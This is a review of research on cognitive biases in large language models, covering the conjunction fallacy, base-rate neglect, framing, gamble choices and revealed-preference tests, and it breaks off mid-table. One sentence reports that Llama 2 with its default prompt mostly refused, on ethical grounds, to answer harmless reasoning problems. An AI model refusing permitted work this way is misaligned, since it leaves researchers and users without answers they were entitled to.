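# Cognitive biases in large language models: what studies have found and what their methods can show

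## What counts as a cognitive bias in a person and in a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure, in a predictable direction, from a *norm*, which is a standard of correct reasoning or choice. The norm may be a rule of logic, probability theory or rational choice. Psychologists have used the idea since the early 1970s to describe the mistakes people make in judging probabilities and weighing options. Since 2022, a growing number of studies have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give a model the short problems that psychologists gave to students and physicians, and compare its answers with the textbook solution and with what people usually say. An answer can only be biased relative to some norm, and much of the debate about biases in people and in models is about which norm to use.

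### Heuristics and the errors they produce

Many of the problems come from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people answer uncertain questions using a few shortcuts, or heuristics, which replace a hard calculation with an easier judgement. These shortcuts usually work, but they can also cause errors. Tversky and Kahneman compared them to the way people judge distance by sight. Distant objects look hazier than near ones, so haze is a fair guide to distance, but relying on it makes objects seem farther away than they are in poor visibility and nearer on a clear day. Someone who knows the shortcut and the weather can predict the direction of the error.

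Several of the best-known problems arise from a shortcut called *representativeness*, in which people judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Half of them learned that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half learned that the proportions were the reverse. By probability theory, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first condition, yet participants in both conditions gave nearly the same answers. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained no relevant information, and participants put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% whichever proportions they had seen. With no sketch at all they correctly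 answered 70% or 30%, so they evidently knew how to use the proportions but ignored them when given even an uninformative description.

Tversky and Kahneman described two more shortcuts. In *availability*, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *anchoring*, they estimate an unknown quantity by starting from a number they already have and adjusting it, usually too little.

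### The norms

The simplest norm is logical validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true, whatever its subject. "All mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; so whales are mammals" is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that lizards are mammals. But its conclusion is true, so the error is easy to miss. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test for *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is.

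The conjunction rule in probability theory is P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone, whether or not they are independent, because every case in which both hold is also a case in which the one holds. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested people's grasp of this rule with what became the field's most famous vignette (a short written scenario followed by a question). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright; she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear marches. Which is more probable, that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. Linda resembles a feminist but not a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description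 fit her better even though it makes it less probable.

Tversky and Kahneman were surprised by the result and tested whether participants had misread the question, perhaps taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They had a new group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which makes that reading less plausible, and 82% still rated the conjunction, a feminist bank teller, higher. When they reworded the plain option as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure fell to 57%. When they asked people which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% chose the conjunction. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. Critics still dispute whether the conjunction rule is the right standard for what participants took the question to mean. The error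 rate also depends a good deal on the wording and on who is answering, which matters when comparing a model's rate with a human one.

Bayes' rule determines how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. The standard exercise is the cab problem, and *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) discusses this version of it. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says the cab was blue, and a court finds that in such light the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

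Imagine the witness watching 100 of the city's cabs go by. Fifteen are blue, and the witness calls 12 of them blue. Eighty-five are green, and the witness mistakenly calls 17 of those blue. That makes 29 reports of "blue", of which 12 are right. In symbols:

P(blue | "blue") = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) ≈ 0.41

The cab was more likely green, despite the witness. The typical answer is 80%, which is the witness's reliability and would be correct if the city had equal numbers of each colour. This is *base-rate neglect*: giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. People do understand the base rate, since almost all of those given the problem without the witness answer 15%. In some versions they also give it some weight. When the problem says instead that the two companies are equally large but green cabs cause 85%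 of the accidents, the calculation stays the same but the median answer falls to 60%, presumably because readers now picture reckless green drivers. Expertise does not protect people much. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which 60 physicians and medical students at Harvard were told about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If the test catches every real case, someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill, because there are some fifty false positives for every true one. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, while almost half said 95%.

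For choices, the norm is expected utility theory. A rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the largest sum, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where u(x) is the value that person puts on outcome x. Since the values are up to the person, a single choice between a safe and a risky option is seldom wrong in itself, but the theory rules out certain combinations of choices. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman trace the theory to four main assumptions: outcomes that come about whichever option one takes should not affect the choice (cancellation); someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C (transitivity); an option that is better in one circumstance and no worse in any other should be chosen (dominance); and different descriptions of the same problem should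 lead to the same choice (invariance). Many theorists have given up cancellation, but hardly any will give up dominance or invariance, even though people violate both.

To test dominance, 150 participants were given two choices. Most (84%) preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most (87%) preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Each preference looks reasonable on its own, but together they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together are better, because they give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. Seventy-three per cent of participants chose the worse pair and 3% the better one.

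The example for invariance is a choice between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. In one version, respondents read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and all 100 live through radiation. In the other, they read that 10 of 100 die during or soon after surgery and none die during radiation. Both versions describe the same outcomes, including later survival. Yet 18% of respondents preferred radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths, and experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. A change in choice caused by describing the same facts differently is called a *framing effect*.

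Some of these norms give a correct answer, so a tester can check a single response against it. Bayes' rule, for example, gives a number for the cab problem. But nobody can compute the probability that Linda is a bank teller, and there is no correct choice between surgery and radiation. In these cases the norm only restricts how two answers may relate to each other, so a tester has to collect both. Testers do this with a *paired test*, which uses two versions of a question that differ only in the feature meant to trigger the bias.

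### Prejudice, plain error and noise

In everyday talk about AI, "bias" usually means prejudice against social groups, which is a different matter. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, separate the norms and clichés about people that models pick up from their training text from biases in reasoning, and test only the latter. Not everyone draws the line there. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, put stereotyping into the same benchmark as anchoring and base-rate neglect, counting it as an error when a model gives a stereotyped answer to a question that its information cannot settle. The Linda problem shows why the two get tangled, since it works by means of a stereotype. But the mistake in it is about conjunctions, and one could set the same trap with tennis results. (Tversky and Kahneman did.)

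Plain errors are momentary lapses, such as a slip in arithmetic or a misread question. Stanovich and West (2001), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, compared how the same people did on most of the classic bias tasks and concluded that such lapses explain only a minor part of the gap between the norms and what people do. Limits on mental capacity explained more on several tasks. In some cases, the pattern of results suggested that researchers had applied the wrong norm or that participants had understood the task differently.

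Noise is variation in answers that has no consistent direction. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from a book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrates the difference between noise and bias with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots all land off target on the same side, another's are widely scattered, and a third's are both scattered and off to one side. In an interview with The Conversation, Kahneman said that bias can show in an individual judgement, while noise appears only in a set of them. The claim about bias seems optimistic for a language model, because a single answer that looks biased may be noise. If a model answers the cab problem with 80%, and nine further attempts give 12%, 95%, 41%, 30% and so on, it would be a mistake to call the first answer base-rate neglect. Ten answers near 80% would suggest a bias.

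### Correct, and human-like

A model can also be wrong in a way no person would be. To catch this, Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, recorded two things about each answer: whether it was correct, and whether a person might have given it, either because it was right or because it was a mistake that people commonly make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi adopted the scheme and tightened it by looking at the working as well. Applied to the cab problem, their version comes out like this:

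| | Human-like | Not human-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 41%, with sound working | 41%, reached by faulty working |
| **Incorrect** | 80%, the usual human mistake | some other figure, or sound working followed by the wrong final answer |

The bottom-left cell, the *human-like error*, is the one that matters for claims about human biases. An overall rate of "human-like" answers is less informative about these biases because it also includes correct answers, even to problems that most people get wrong.

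The scheme works only if the question allows a wrong answer that a person would be unlikely to give. If a model can choose only between the two statements about Linda, every wrong answer matches the human error, and a program that chose at random would commit the conjunction fallacy half the time. Binz and Schulz therefore added a third option, neither correct nor plausible for a person to choose, to problems that had only two.

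### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings developers adjust by training. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every possible next token. A program then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet. GPT-3, the model that Binz and Schulz tested, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and learned from hundreds of billions of words. Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not especially likely to answer questions. Developers then train it further. In *instruction tuning*, they use examples of requests with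 suitable replies. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they reward the kinds of output that human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they can reward correct answers directly. These methods could push a model toward different answers to the cab problem, since a rater may well find 80% convincing, while an automatic checker would mark it wrong.

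Many newer systems are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The safety report gives a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube", while one with reasoning goes through a pencil and a candle before settling on coffee beans. An experimenter can vary how much of this text a model may produce, called its *reasoning budget*, which has no close counterpart in a human study.

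The *prompt* is the text the experimenter types. Developers may put their own fixed text before it, and this can determine the result. With the default text in place, two versions of Meta's Llama 2 mostly refused, on ethical grounds, to answer Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's problems, so the researchers removed that text.

*Temperature* controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability at temperature T is

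pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a low temperature nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and at zero the program takes that token every time. Binz and Schulz used zero to get answers that do not vary. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left the setting at its default, as most users do, and put each problem to each model ten times. The setting can change how biased a model appears. If a model at temperature 1 gives the feminist bank teller a probability of 55% and the plain bank teller 45%, it will commit the conjunction fallacy on about 55% of runs, which is close to chance. At zero the same model will commit it on every run, more often than Tversky and Kahneman's students did.

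### Why anyone expected human biases in a model

The usual argument is that language models may inherit human biases because biased people wrote their training text. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) make this argument in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, as do Huang and colleagues, who add that some biases may come from the later training on human ratings. This is a reasonable guess, but the training text could also supply the correct answers to bias tests. Much of what people have written about the Linda and cab problems is in textbooks, next to the right answer, and a model trained on those textbooks can give that answer without being good at probability. Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3's training data probably included their vignettes or close copies.

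Some philosophers would object to the word "cognitive" because it seems to assume that a model has cognition to be biased. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests a way to avoid this objection by using the term for unexpected but systematic deviations from the best performance on a task, with no claim about minds. Huang and colleagues likewise define a model's cognitive bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from a correct answer that one can compute. Their definition is clear but a little too narrow for their own benchmark, which includes opinion questions with no correct answer. On those questions, the bias is choosing whichever option comes first. Defining bias as a departure from a norm covers both cases, because it is also a norm that the order of the options shouldn't affect the choice, a form of invariance.

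Biased behaviour has practical consequences whether or not the model has a mind. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a test of 45 models, points to decision-support systems that use language models to summarise documents and analyse scenarios. Huang and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, legal analysis and financial decisions, as well as the now common practice of having one model grade another's output. A grader that favours the answer it reads first will rank students, or other models, partly by the order in which it reads their answers. A medical assistant with the framing effect of the lung-cancer study would steer a patient towards or away from surgery depending on whether the leaflet gave the number of survivors or the number of deaths.

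## Famous psychology problems put to language models

The simplest way to look for a cognitive bias in a language model is to give it a vignette from the psychology literature and read the answer. Most such studies date from 2022 to 2024 and tested models that their developers have since replaced. These studies still matter, partly because later papers cite them (not always correctly) and partly because the studies exposed the method's weaknesses.

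### Twelve vignettes for GPT-3

In 2022 Binz and Schulz put twelve vignettes to the largest version of GPT-3. All twelve answers were human-like. Six were correct, and the other six were the mistakes that people usually make.

GPT-3 rated Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Another problem compares a hospital that has about 45 births a day with one that has about 15, and asks which records more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. GPT-3 answered that the two would record equally many, as most people do. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because percentages vary more in small samples. GPT-3 also failed all three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short arithmetic problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. GPT-3's answer for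 the price of the ball was 10 cents, but the total would then be $1.20, so the correct price is 5 cents.

On some problems GPT-3 did better than most people. It put the probability that the cab was blue at 0.4, close to the exact 0.41. It also solved Peter Wason's card selection task, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. However, the prompt described the cards as having a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, apparently a leftover from another version of the task. GPT-3 gave the textbook answer anyway, so it may have matched the problem to a familiar one instead of working from the description.

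Binz and Schulz had the same suspicion and slightly altered some of the vignettes. They kept the cab problem's description, with only green and blue cabs in the city, but asked for the probability that the cab was black. GPT-3 answered 0.2, which the problem gives as the witness's error rate. When they listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. When they wrote that the bat cost $1.00 more than the *bat*, it still priced the ball at 10 cents.

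The fourth altered problem was originally about poisonous and harmless pills, and GPT-3 had solved that version. Binz and Schulz replaced the pills with coloured objects, some of which cause a box to make a sound. A green object sets off the box and a yellow one does not. GPT-3 answered that the two together would not have set off the box without the yellow one, and then that the green one would work alone. When Binz and Schulz asked the misleading question of why the green one does not work alone, GPT-3 gave an answer that accepted the false premise and contradicted its earlier one.

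Binz and Schulz designed the alterations to confuse the model and printed four that did. These striking failures show that a small change can make the model fail, but not how often that happens.

The unaltered vignettes have a similar limit. GPT-3's answer about Linda shows that the model could commit the conjunction fallacy, but one problem of this kind cannot show how often it would do so with other characters and jobs. The reason for the error is also unclear. GPT-3 may have chosen the feminist bank teller because the description resembles a feminist, because many web pages about Linda report that people choose that option, or because it tended to favour the longer statement. All these explanations predict the same answer to the original problem, so separating them would require new characters and reworded options. Correct answers are just as ambiguous. Binz and Schulz concluded that they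 could not distinguish reasoning from parroting with vignettes alone, and moved on to problems generated by a program, including thousands of choices between gambles.

### Errors that grew with model size, then mostly vanished

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, addressed two of these weaknesses, the small number of items and their fame, by creating 200 new items. They gave the new items to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4, and to 455 people, who each answered four.

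Of the new items, 150 imitated the three problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test. Fifty were versions of the bat-and-ball problem. Another 50 were versions of a question about machines: if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. The last 50 involved doubling. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, it half-fills the cave on day 59, not day 30.

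The remaining fifty items were *semantic illusions*, questions with a hidden false assumption. The classic example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and people tend to answer "two", although it was Noah's ark. These items need no arithmetic, so poor arithmetic can't explain a model's errors, but the model might lack the relevant fact. To rule that out, Hagendorff and colleagues reset the model after each such error and asked for the fact directly. They counted the error as human-like only if the model then answered correctly.

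They sorted the answers into correct, "intuitive" (the error that the item tends to prompt) and "atypical" (anything else). The small early models mostly gave atypical answers, such as GPT-1's "a lot" in response to one question. Fewer than 5% of their answers to the reflection items were intuitive errors. That figure rose to 21% for a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and to between 70% and 90% for the largest versions, compared with 55% for people. The last of the large GPT-3 models, davinci-003, gave the intuitive answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 gave the intuitive answer 15% of the time and the correct one 59% of the time. ChatGPT-4 never gave the intuitive answer and was correct 96% of the time, compared with 38% for people. On the semantic illusions, correct answers rose from 18% for davinci-003 to 74% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 88% for ChatGPT-4.

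The rise is easier to explain than the fall. A trick question works only on someone who understands enough of it to be misled, and the smallest models did not. Some of their correct answers were also accidental. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models got 15% of the reflection items right, but nearly all of these were machine problems, which can be solved by repeating the most frequent number. These models tended to do that whatever the question.

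The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, while the older models answered in a phrase or a sentence. Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether this explained why the ChatGPT models made fewer intuitive errors. When they told davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but much of its algebra was wrong, and it answered only 28% of the problems correctly. When they told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88% and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly. Writing out the working therefore helped, but it can't explain all of the improvement.

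Model size probably doesn't explain the difference either, since OpenAI derived ChatGPT-3.5 from davinci-003 and the two are likely to be of similar size. The remaining explanation is training. OpenAI had expanded its use of human feedback, and the newer models may also have been trained on many problems of this type. Hagendorff and colleagues showed how much exposure to similar problems can help by putting solved examples in front of each question. Two examples raised davinci-003's accuracy on the machine problems from 2% to 92%, and seven raised its accuracy on the doubling problems from 12% to 92%. Seven examples seem unlikely to have taught the model about exponential growth. Every doubling problem in the set has the same solution, the total time minus one, and a model can copy that rule without understanding it. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT could have learned the same rule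 in training. This explanation works less well for the semantic illusions, which vary much more. Even with ten or more solved examples, davinci-003 got only about two-thirds of them right.

The paper's full title says that the biases "disappeared in ChatGPT". That fairly describes ChatGPT-4's results on the reflection items, but the study covered only two kinds of trick question and did not test anchoring, framing or the conjunction fallacy.

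Its human results also cast doubt on Binz and Schulz's conclusion that GPT-3's errors on the altered vignettes were unlike human ones. That conclusion seems right for the black cab. But people overlooked the false assumption in 64% of their answers to the semantic illusions, and "the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat" is a similar trap. Many people would probably miss the change and say 10 cents.

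### The same question asked again

Hagendorff and colleagues, like Binz and Schulz, set the temperature to zero, which hides any variation in a model's answers. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, found such variation when they repeated their test. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard problems on five well-known biases in March 2023, and in August they gave the same problems to both again and to GPT-4.

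Several answers changed between March and August. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered a breast cancer screening problem that requires Bayes' rule in March but not in August, and Bard did the reverse. On a problem about treating a disease, both models showed a framing effect in March, but Bard no longer did in August. Updates to the models or ordinary variation between runs could explain these changes.

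Talboy and Fuller concluded that they had demonstrated all five biases, but their evidence is uneven. To test anchoring, they asked whether the percentage of African countries that belong to the United Nations is higher or lower than 95. The correct figure is 100%. Bard answered 54% in March and 28% in August. Both answers are wrong, but neither is close to 95, and Talboy and Fuller remark that the models arguably ignored the anchor. In any case, to detect anchoring, one would need to ask the question with two different numbers and compare the answers.

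Another problem described a shy, helpful man called Steve and asked which of five jobs he was likely to have. All three models said librarian. Talboy and Fuller count this as an error because they consider the five jobs equally likely. But some of the jobs are more common than others, and the description is also evidence about which job Steve has.

A version of the screening problem also contains an error. It gives an incidence of 10%, a test that detects 80% of cases, and a correct answer of 7.7%. With these figures, a positive result would make cancer less likely, and more than 100% of healthy women would have to test positive. An incidence of 1% would fit the other figures.

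Each session also began with a prompt to imagine being a human without reference materials, and a note that guesses were acceptable, so a model that answered as people do may have been following instructions.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi made repetition part of the design. They put twelve tasks to seven models ten times each. Converted from proportions into counts, each out of 120, their results were:

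| Model | Correct, sound working | Correct, faulty working | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83 | 14 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 66 | 12 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 43 | 28 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 5 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70b | 18 | 6 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 2 13b | 6 | 23 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7b | 3 | 23 | 20 | 73 | 1 |

GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with sound reasoning 69.2% of the time. Across all seven models, only 80 of the 419 wrong answers (19%) matched the error that people typically make. Excluding the three Llama 2 models, which were weak at these tasks, raises that share to only 29%. The other errors included miscalculations, bad logic and cases where a model's reasoning reached the right answer but its final answer was different. For example, Bard's reasoning showed that two cards needed turning over, but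 its final answer was one.

The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated. GPT-4 got the Linda problem right six times out of ten, and a problem about interpreting an AIDS test five times out of ten. A researcher who asked each question only once could have reached different conclusions about GPT-4's ability to reason about probability, depending on which answers it happened to give.

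There are also signs of memorisation. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is hidden behind one of three doors and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, though most people think it makes no difference. The models answered the classic version correctly in 68 of 70 attempts, and all except Claude 2 mentioned the problem by name in some of their answers. Llama 2 13b was right all ten times, but its reasoning was sound in at most four. Psychologists have also written easier versions of some of these tasks, which people solve more often. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tried three of these, and only the easier AIDS task generally helped the models. On the card task, GPT-4 gave nine correct answers to the classic version and six to the easier one. The researchers suggest that the classic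 wording is more familiar from training.

### How later work reports these results

*CogBias*, a 2026 benchmark paper by Huang and colleagues, cites Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi for the claim that GPT-4 shows base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy about as often as people do. The original results contradict this. GPT-4 made five human-like errors in 120 answers, all on the card selection task, with one on the classic version and four on the easier one. It made none on the Linda problem, where its four wrong answers were wrong in some other way, whereas 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students committed the fallacy. It also made none on the AIDS task, the closest task in the set to a test of base-rate neglect.

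Claude 2 committed the conjunction fallacy in at least seven of its ten answers, and GPT-3.5 in at least six. The claim would have been more accurate about these models, though it would still be based on a single vignette.

Huang and colleagues also credit Hagendorff and colleagues with showing that models display anchoring, framing and other biases at human rates. Hagendorff's team tested neither anchoring nor framing, and the rates they found were mostly far from human ones, higher in the large GPT-3 models and much lower in ChatGPT-4. Neither mistake affects Huang and colleagues' new measurements, but a reader who relied on their summary of earlier work would believe nearly the opposite of what these studies found.

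### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 put classic problems to more recent models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested whether models would reproduce the effects found in sixteen bias experiments already run on a sample of people. The models acted as "digital twins", answering as particular individuals would. Google's Gemma 4 reproduced five of the sixteen, most of the other models six or seven, and DeepSeek V4-Flash eleven.

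When the models failed to reproduce a human result, they were often more rational than the people they were imitating. If one outcome is more frequent than another, the best policy is to bet on it every time. Every model did so, compared with 30% of the people. The sunk-cost problem tests whether money already spent makes people more likely to carry on with something, and the effect was reversed in every model except V4-Flash. Since the models were role-playing, these figures measure how well they imitate people, not how biased they are otherwise. V4-Flash also reproduced more of the human-like errors than the two older DeepSeek models in the test, which reproduced seven each, so the results don't suggest that such errors simply fade as models improve.

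Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They mention, without giving figures, that the latest models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on the classic tests. Their own experiment used fifty textbook probability exercises and twenty problems chosen because intuition misleads people, and they asked each question four times. Average accuracy was 96% on the exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84%.

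Avena and colleagues also compared well-known paradoxes with disguised versions that kept the same structure but told a different story. The models were nearly perfect on most of the originals, and on average did over 20% worse on the disguised ones. They take this as evidence that the models were partly recognising the problems rather than reasoning about them. If anything, the comparison understates the effect, because some of the stronger models recognised the original paradoxes in the disguised versions. But a new story can also make a problem harder, and the study had no human participants to show by how much.

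One problem avoids this difficulty, because recognising it leads to the wrong answer. It is a Monty Hall game in which the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors at random from those that hide a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three cases, each with a starting probability of 1/3:

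- If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one, which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
- If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal that sheep, so this case contributes nothing.

The probability that the contestant already has the valuable sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should not switch. Several models gave switching as the answer, which is the mistake of someone who remembers the famous answer and has not noticed that the question is different. The usual human mistake is to think that switching makes no difference.

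## Gambles, budgets and investments as tests of rational choice

Vignettes are few and well known, and may have been in a model's training data. Economists often test people instead by collecting many small choices between gambles or goods and checking whether any stable set of preferences could explain them all. A program can generate thousands of such problems, which makes them easy to give to a language model. Much of the evidence that models sometimes choose rationally comes from these studies.

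### Thirteen thousand gambles

The *expected value* of a gamble is the average amount it would pay over many plays. An 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected value of 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200. Someone who turns it down for a sure $3,000 gives up $200 in expected value, and this shortfall is called the *regret* of the choice.

Binz and Schulz gave four sizes of GPT-3 over 13,000 choices between two gambles and compared their average regret with that of people. Only the largest version did better than chance, and people did better still. GPT-3 is unlikely to have memorised thousands of answers, so the largest version's result is stronger evidence of skill than one correct answer to the cab problem. But average regret measures only how much expected value the choices lose. A model that makes random errors can have the same average as one that always avoids risk, so the score cannot reveal a bias.

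Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 for biases with 17 problems from Kahneman and Tversky's work on *prospect theory*, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles. They recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave to each option and compared the problems in pairs. GPT-3 showed three of six human biases. Its choices differed between gains and losses (a *framing effect*). It preferred guaranteed outcomes even at a slightly lower expected value (the *certainty effect*). It also gave more weight to the difference between two small probabilities, such as 1% and 2%, than to the same difference between larger ones, such as 41% and 42%.

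The probabilities listed in the paper's appendix make the evidence for these biases look weaker. One pair of problems starts with a choice between a sure $2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second problem removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. The cancellation rule of expected utility theory implies that this change should not affect the choice. GPT-3 chose the riskier option 20% of the time in the first problem and 39% in the second, which fits a certainty effect. Yet it favoured the safer option in both, so at temperature zero it would have looked consistent. Another pair offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000, then divides both probabilities by four. A certainty effect should make the $4,000 option more popular once the $3,000 is no longer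 certain, but GPT-3 chose it 28% of the time before the change and 22% after.

The evidence on small probabilities is mixed too. Someone who overweights a 0.1% chance should prefer a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 to a sure gain of $5, and a sure loss of $5 to a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000. GPT-3 usually made the opposite choices, taking the gamble 10% of the time when it could win and 83% of the time when it could lose.

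### Checking that choices fit together

Scoring choices by regret also counts a matter of taste as a mistake. Most people get less out of a second $1,000 than out of the first. If the value of x dollars is √x, for example, the gamble on $4,000 is worth 0.8 × √4,000 ≈ 50.6 and the sure $3,000 is worth √3,000 ≈ 54.8. The sure amount is then the right choice under expected utility theory, although its regret is $200. This reluctance to gamble, called *risk aversion*, is an error only if the chooser has a different goal, such as the highest average winnings.

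Economists can avoid judging tastes by checking only whether choices contradict each other. Suppose an agent spends $10 on apples and bread on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. On each day the other day's bundle would have cost only $8, so the agent apparently preferred Monday's bundle on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. No stable preference explains both purchases if the agent always prefers more to less.

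Choices that contain no such contradiction, even through a longer chain of purchases, satisfy the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy this axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them all. A tester can therefore check whether an agent's choices are rational in this sense without knowing what the agent wants.

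Afriat also devised a measure of how serious the contradictions are, the *critical cost efficiency index*. A bundle counts as rejected only if it cost less than some fraction e of the budget, and the index is the largest e, up to 1, at which no contradictions remain. In the example, each rejected bundle cost $8 out of $10, so the index is 0.8. Consistent choices score 1. Like regret, the index doesn't show in which direction choices deviate, and a low score may reflect noise rather than bias.

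### GPT-3.5 on a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, told GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods, at prices that changed from task to task. There were four sets of tasks, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; payments today and in a month; money for the model and for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set of 25 tasks 100 times and calculated one index from each run. They gave the same tasks to people, using a sample of 347 Americans for the whole study. They also simulated choosers who divided their points at random, and 99.9% of these violated the axiom, which shows that the test could detect arbitrary choices.

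GPT-3.5's scores were nearly perfect, and higher than people's in all four sets. Chen and colleagues then changed the presentation. The original wording gave the number of units that one point would buy, and the new wording gave the number of points that one unit would cost. In another version, GPT-3.5 had to pick one of 11 ready-made bundles. The average index in each case was:

| Goods | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, new price wording | GPT-3.5, 11 bundles |
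|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

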